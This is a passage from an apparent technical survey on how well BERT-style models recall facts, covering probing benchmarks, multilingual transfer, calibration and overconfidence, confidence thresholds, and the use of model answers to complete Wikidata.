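About 19% of InformBERT's errors on LAMA involve words missing from its vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Only fairly common names get their own token, so these words are mostly names that the pretraining text seldom mentions. The figure doesn't show whether the errors occur because the names are split into several tokens or because they are rare, and a larger vocabulary would fix only the splitting.

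### Specialist fields and later events

BERT was pretrained on books and encyclopedia articles, which contain little writing by specialists for other specialists. BioLAMA, a 2021 collection of about 49,000 biomedical facts, tests models that were either further trained or trained entirely on biomedical text. Even with tuned prompts, the best model's top five answers included the accepted one less than a fifth of the time. The models also gave similar answers when the prompt named no subject, so training on text from the right field had not removed the prompt bias seen on LAMA.

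The training text also stops at a certain date. BERT came out in 2018, so it can't have learned anything about COVID-19, but it will still fill in a blank about the disease. It is harder to notice when a fact has changed. For "Dani Alves plays with [MASK]", LAMA accepts only Barcelona, a club the footballer left in 2016, three years before the test appeared. BERT-large answers Santos (9%), Porto (8%) and Sporting (5%), which look like guesses based on his Portuguese name.

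Even a model that had stored Alves's whole career would have trouble with this question. The training text includes sentences from many years, and the present tense in the prompt doesn't specify which year is meant. Long spells at a club also produce more sentences than recent transfers do, so the frequency effects favour old answers. A newer encoder has a later cut-off date but still has this bias.

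### The language of the question

Multilingual LAMA, a translation of LAMA's questions into 53 languages, shows that the language of a question can change the answer. When asked in Italian, multilingual BERT tends to name Italy as the country where something originated. Writers of Italian probably mention Italy more than other writers do, so this may be the effect of frequent objects again, with different frequent objects in each language. Some of the differences may come from the test itself. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-translated templates contain errors of grammar and meaning, and that facts from English-centred sources leave out much that matters elsewhere.

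In their own study, from September 2026, they ran the experiment that was too expensive in 2022. They deleted facts from the training text and trained again. The 572-million-parameter models are left-to-right, so the results are not direct evidence about BERT. The first model in the table below was trained on English text and no Persian. The others started as copies of it and were then trained on a large amount of Persian text. The test covers 500 facts, each with five possible answers. The wrong answers are close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

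| Persian training text | Share deleted (%) | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 26.0 |
| Complete | 0 | 46.6 |
| Without some sentences that mention no test subject or object | 7.8 | 47.2 |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and object | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| Without all sentences that mention the subject | 8.5 | 32.4 |

Deleting nearly 8% of the text had no measurable effect as long as the relevant sentences stayed in. Deleting the 0.6% that mention the subject and object together lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and deleting every sentence about the subject lowered it by 14. Oji and colleagues suggest that the models also learn facts from passages in which one sentence names the subject and a later one names the object. Elazar and colleagues counted only pairs within a sentence, so their figures leave out part of the influence of co-occurrence if BERT learns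 the same way.

The model's knowledge in English carried over only partly to Persian. With every mention of the subjects deleted from the Persian text, the model correctly recalled in Persian 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. With the complete Persian text, it recalled 59.7% of the facts it knew in English.

The subject's frequency also mattered, unlike on LAMA. After the same deletion, hardly any facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text transferred, while about half of the facts about subjects with one to ten million mentions did. The closely matched wrong answers may explain the contrast with LAMA, because they make it harder for the model to guess correctly when it has learned little about the subject.

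Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, against 196,000 for internationally known subjects, and facts about the Persian-world subjects transferred less often (25.0% against 41.5%). When Oji and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random, facts about the Persian-world subjects transferred more often (55.2% against 48.7%). The model could then often pick out the one Iranian city on the list from the Persian name alone.

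## Whether the model's confidence reveals its errors

BERT is often wrong, but it could still be useful if the probability it assigns to each answer showed which answers to doubt. Users could then keep the confident answers and check or discard the rest. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues found some evidence for this on T-REx, where the log-probability of BERT-large's top answer correlated strongly with whether that answer was right.

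The 23 T-REx examples printed in the paper show the same tendency. BERT-large gave its top answer a probability of at least 50% in six of them. Five of those six answers match the accepted one, including "Malayalam" (82%) for the native language of the Indian actor Mammootty. The sixth is "dogs", where the accepted answer is "dog". Only three of the other 17 top answers match.

But a correlation shows only that accuracy tends to rise with confidence. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and 60% of the time when its confidence is 99%. Its confidence would help rank its answers but would be far higher than its accuracy. Calibration is a stricter requirement. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

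### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, one can sort a model's answers by confidence and divide them into $M$ groups with equal numbers of answers. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in group $m$, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of that group's answers that are right. An older version of the measure uses fixed ranges of confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, some of which may contain very few answers.

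A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% has an error of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the right answers. The Brier score also takes this into account:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer adds 0.71 to the sum if its confidence was 84%, but only 0.09 if it was 30%. Always reporting 50% scores 0.25. A model with accuracy $a$ that always reports $a$ scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.16 for the model that is right 20% of the time.

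### Confidence when the answers are listed

Kissling and colleagues measured the calibration of more than two dozen models, eight of them masked, on BEAR's multiple-choice questions, using five wordings for each relation. They used a softmax to turn the candidates' sentence scores into shares. The single-template confidence is the winner's share:

$$C = \frac{e^{\ell_{\max}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\ell_i}}$$

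where $\ell_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, $K$ is the number of candidates, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest score.

If three candidates score −10, −12 and −13, their shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The confidence is the largest share, 0.84, and the margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up, 0.73. The paraphrase average is the sum of the answer's confidence under the wordings where it wins, divided by five. If this answer wins under three of the five wordings, with a confidence of 0.84 each time, the average is 0.51.

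The table gives calibration errors, using 20 groups of answers, with one template and with the paraphrase average:

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | One template | Paraphrase average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **109 to 125 million parameters** | | | | |
| BERT-base | masked | 18.1 | 0.454 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 16.0 | 0.482 | 0.165 |
| OPT-125M | left-to-right | 15.6 | 0.299 | 0.116 |
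| **335 to 355 million parameters** | | | | |
| BERT-large | masked | 19.3 | 0.452 | 0.198 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.1 | 0.441 | 0.144 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 22.0 | 0.400 | 0.116 |
| OPT-350M | left-to-right | 19.0 | 0.265 | 0.098 |
| **8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | left-to-right | 62.2 | 0.086 | 0.048 |

With one template, the models are consistently overconfident, so adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence, about 65% for BERT-large and 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages are similar, but Llama is right three times as often.

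Llama's advantage could come from its size or from its left-to-right training. OPT-350M helps to separate the two, since it is trained left-to-right but is no larger than the encoders. It is about as accurate as BERT-large, but its single-template error is 0.187 lower, which is about half of the gap between BERT-large and Llama. Size matters too, since the error within the OPT family falls from 0.265 with 350 million parameters to 0.154 with 6.7 billion. The models also differ in their training text, so this division is only rough.

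Using the margin takes little computing because it needs only one template, and it lowers the error from 0.452 to 0.302 for BERT-large and from 0.265 to 0.139 for OPT-350M. The paraphrase average lowers the error further but takes about five times as much computing. With one template, ModernBERT-large is only slightly better calibrated than the older encoders, but averaging over paraphrases brings it close to the OPT models.

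However, part of this improvement arises because, when the wordings disagree, the method takes the answer that won with the lowest confidence. Suppose four wordings give Florence at 0.9 and the fifth gives Rome at 0.3. The method picks Rome, with an average confidence of 0.06 across the five wordings. If Florence is correct, this counts as good calibration, since the model gave a wrong answer with very low confidence, but a user would have been better off with Florence. When Kissling and colleagues chose the most frequent answer instead, BERT-large's error was 0.278 and RoBERTa-large's was 0.228. Even these figures are slightly too low, because cases without enough agreement counted as having no error.

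Agreement across wordings alone is a poor measure of confidence. If confidence is the share of wordings that give the chosen answer, BERT-large's best Brier score is 0.310, worse than always reporting 50%. This fits the results from ParaRel, where BERT-large often gave the same wrong answer under several wordings.

Averaging over paraphrases improves BERT-large's Brier score from 0.373 with one template to 0.196, but that is still worse than the score of about 0.156 it would get by always reporting its accuracy of 19.3% as its confidence. RoBERTa-large (0.158 against 0.166) and ModernBERT-large (0.148 against 0.172) do slightly better than their constant baselines. These comparisons are approximate, because the accuracies are averages over the five wordings and choosing the least confident answer probably lowers accuracy. Gemma-7B, a left-to-right model with an accuracy of 62.4%, scores 0.083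 against 0.235, so its confidence contains far more information about which answers are right.

### Why masked models are more overconfident

Kissling and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the pseudo-log-likelihood, the sentence score for masked models. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) point out in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* that a masked language model does not explicitly define a probability for each sentence. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that its predictions need not be consistent with one another. In a language with two words, three numbers determine the probabilities of all four two-word sentences. A masked model gives four separate probabilities for the same sentences, one for each position and each possible neighbour, and these can contradict one another.

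Even a masked model with perfectly consistent predictions would appear overconfident under this score. Consider a sentence with only two tokens, a subject $s$ and an answer $o$, and two candidate answers that are equally common. The difference between their pseudo-log-likelihoods is

$$\log \frac{P(o_1 \mid s)}{P(o_2 \mid s)} + \log \frac{P(s \mid o_1)}{P(s \mid o_2)} = 2 \log \frac{P(o_1 \mid s)}{P(o_2 \mid s)}$$

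because Bayes' rule makes the two terms on the left equal. The score counts the association between subject and answer twice, once in each direction, which squares the odds. If the model's real confidence in the first answer is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, the score turns this into 9 to 1, or 90%. A left-to-right model that reads the subject first counts the association only once. Real sentences are more complicated, since the other words also affect the score, but the example shows how the scoring can create overconfidence that was not in the model's predictions.

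BERT is also overconfident at the mask itself, so the scoring isn't the only cause. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, expanded LAMA-UHN to 4,100 templates, about a hundred for each relation, and compared the probability of BERT's top word with its accuracy. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 21.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 20.5 for BERT-large. The gap was only 10.0 points for a version of BERT-large trained with all the pieces of a word hidden together. In their measure, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, so the calibration errors could be larger than these gaps.

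Models trained to predict hidden words can be well calibrated. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested RoBERTa-base on hidden words in ordinary Wikipedia text and found a calibration error of only about 3.9 percentage points. The error was 4.3 points when half of the words were hidden instead of 15%. Training encourages good calibration because the penalty, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word occurs.

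That result is an average over all kinds of words, including many that grammar makes easy to predict. A model can be well calibrated on "the" and "was" and still be overconfident about birthplaces. Fact questions also give the model much less context than it had in training, and many are about subjects it has rarely encountered. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory of calibration for left-to-right models and predicts well-calibrated answers only for questions that resemble the training data.

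The theory also gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning. Later training can make a left-to-right model overconfident too. Zhao and colleagues found that the original Llama2-7B was underconfident by 9 points when given four worked examples, while the version trained to follow instructions was overconfident by 21. Beyond fact triples, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that question-answering models were often overconfident, with confidence close to 0 or 1.

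Temperature scaling can partly correct this kind of overconfidence. It divides all the scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the scores −10, −12 and −13 become −5, −6 and −6.5, and the top answer's confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Desai and Durrett (2020) found in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* that this improved the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa on classification tasks they had been fine-tuned on, as long as the test data resembled the training data. Choosing $T$ requires questions with known answers, and a single constant can do little when the model's confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

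Kissling and colleagues averaged the token scores of each sentence instead of adding them up. This lowered the calibration error, but it also lowered the accuracy and compressed the confidence scores so much that OPT-1.3B's confidence never exceeded 50%. When a model is usually wrong, such low scores produce a small calibration error whether or not they distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

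### More options and words such as "possibly"

When Kissling and colleagues added candidate answers to BEAR's one-to-one questions, both accuracy and confidence fell. In left-to-right models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so calibration improved considerably. The effect was weaker in masked models. For BERT-base, going from very few candidates to slightly more made calibration worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

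The calibration error of masked models and larger left-to-right models hardly changed beyond 15 to 20 candidates. The meaning of 80% confidence therefore depends on how many alternatives the test offers and how plausible they are.

The team also added words of doubt or certainty to the templates, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan". A model that took "possibly" into account should favor one candidate over the others less strongly. Adding the word did tend to reduce overconfidence. Phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that" had weaker and less consistent effects, perhaps because people rarely write them.

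"Certainly" didn't reliably increase overconfidence. It also reduced overconfidence in two Gemma models trained to follow instructions, so the word's meaning alone doesn't explain its effect. The additions also lowered accuracy. For example, "possibly" lowered it by 3.0 points for BERT-large and 1.1 for ModernBERT-large, and "I'm 25% confident that" lowered it by 15 points for Gemma-7B.

### Answering only when confident

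Even if a model is poorly calibrated and overconfident, a user can filter out bad answers by discarding those below a confidence threshold, as long as right answers usually have higher confidence than wrong ones. Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023) tested this in *Selective-LAMA* with BERT and RoBERTa on LAMA's questions, using the probability at the mask as the measure of confidence.

Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers. It should also reduce risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the area would equal the error rate when the system answers every question.

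Two relations show how much this can differ when accuracy is nearly the same:

| BERT-base | Capitals | Languages people used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| Error rate | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| Share of answers that are among the model's five most common | 8.4% | 78.4% |

For capitals, the ten most confident answers are all correct, with probabilities above 99%. For languages, four of the ten most confident answers count as wrong, though one of them, Cantonese for the Hong Kong film-maker Lau Kar-leung, is wrong only because the answer key has "Chinese". BERT-base also gives Arabic for Muhammad Ali, with a probability of 56%, and Latin for the Dutch poet Adrianus Valerius, with 61%, probably because of their names. A misleading name can raise the model's confidence as easily as a stored fact can, and the probability doesn't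 show which is responsible.

Yoshikawa and Okazaki compared seven measures of confidence, including the answer's lead over the second-ranked word and the change in its probability when the subject is added to the template. The change in probability should detect answers that come from the template alone. It worked better than the plain probability for RoBERTa-base on T-REx, while the lead over the second-ranked word worked better for BERT-base. No measure was best for every model and dataset, and the plain probability was consistently a strong choice. Even the change in probability doesn't distinguish recall from a guess based on the subject's name.

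They also argue that lucky guesses inflate accuracy more easily than the area under the curve, but the difference is small. Across relations, the share of correct answers that are among those the model favours correlates at 0.387 with BERT-base's accuracy and at 0.344 with the area (reversed so that higher is better).

### Filling the gaps in Wikidata

Wikidata lacks millions of facts, such as the native languages of most of the people it lists. A program could use BERT's confident answers to fill such gaps if they were reliable enough. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, tested whether BERT-large could do this with a precision of 90%, meaning that nine out of ten of the answers kept are right. For comparison, the makers of the database YAGO report that over 95% of its facts are correct.

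The researchers randomly sampled almost four million facts from Wikidata, covering the same 41 relations as T-REx. Many of the subjects have no Wikipedia article, and nearly half of the answers have more than one token. For each relation, they ranked BERT's answers by probability and went down the list until precision fell below 90%. They then tried to improve the results with automatically found prompts, further training and a larger vocabulary.

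Next, they applied the best version for each relation to facts that Wikidata lacks, keeping only answers above the threshold they had found. Annotators searched the web to check 50 of these for each relation:

| Relation | LAMA: covered at 90% precision (%) | Random facts: covered at 90% precision (%) | Same, best version (%) | Missing facts: above the threshold (%) | Missing facts: judged correct (%) |
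| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native language | 68 | 61 | 79 | 86 | 82 |
| Spoken language | 33 | 26 | 51 | 77 | 82 |
| Citizenship | 0 | 0 | 23 | 28 | 90 |
| Language of a film | 0 | 0.3 | 29 | 37 | 76 |
| Headquarters | 52 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 82 |
| Developer | 64 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 62 |
| Manufacturer | 86 | 3 | 15 | 0.8 | 22 |

LAMA greatly overstates what BERT can contribute on the last three relations. For manufacturers, the share of facts covered falls from 86% on LAMA to 3% on the other collection. LAMA has only one-token answers, and many of its questions about manufacturers contain the answer in the product's name. For birthplaces, BERT covers less than 1% of the facts on either collection at a confidence threshold that ensures 90% precision.

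The threshold also worked less well on the missing facts. The team had chosen it to give 90% precision, but only citizenship reached that level, and manufacturers fell to 22%. With 50 checked answers per relation, a result of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too small to explain the shortfall for developers or manufacturers. The subjects that lack an entry are probably more obscure than those that have one, or differ in some other way.

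Newer methods can attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate above each threshold from questions with known answers, adds a safety margin, and picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while staying within the permitted error rate. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and in Wikidata the missing facts evidently didn't resemble the existing ones closely enough.

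Wikidata had about 265,000 native-language facts and lacked 7.9 million. BERT's answers exceeded the threshold for 6.8 million of the missing facts, and if 82% are right, 5.6 million would be correct additions. But only 16% of the people in the checked sample have an English Wikipedia article, so BERT's training text probably didn't mention most of them. Veseli and colleagues call this a strong ability to generalize, based on correlations such as the one between a person's name and language.

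The remaining 18% would add about 1.2 million wrong facts to the database. Most would probably concern people whose names suggest another language, as with Daniel Ceccaldi, and nothing in the database would mark them as guesses. The estimate of 82% may be too high, because it includes 34% that the annotators considered plausible without finding direct evidence. The annotators could see the names too. Having a person check each suggestion would avoid most of these problems. The team estimates this would cost about 40 cents per fact, versus about two dollars to enter one by hand.

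A much larger model improved the results mainly for similar relations. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at about 90% precision. Two-thirds of these state which language a work is written in. At 90% precision, GPT-3 covered 70% of the known native-language facts and BERT-large covered 58%. At 95% precision, GPT-3 covered 22% and BERT-large covered 43%, so GPT-3 was not better at picking out its most reliable answers for this relation.

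Adding the top Google result to GPT-3's prompt made it harder to filter out errors by confidence. The share of native-language facts the model covered at 90% precision fell from 70% to zero. The researchers attribute such losses to misleading passages, which made the model confident in wrong answers.
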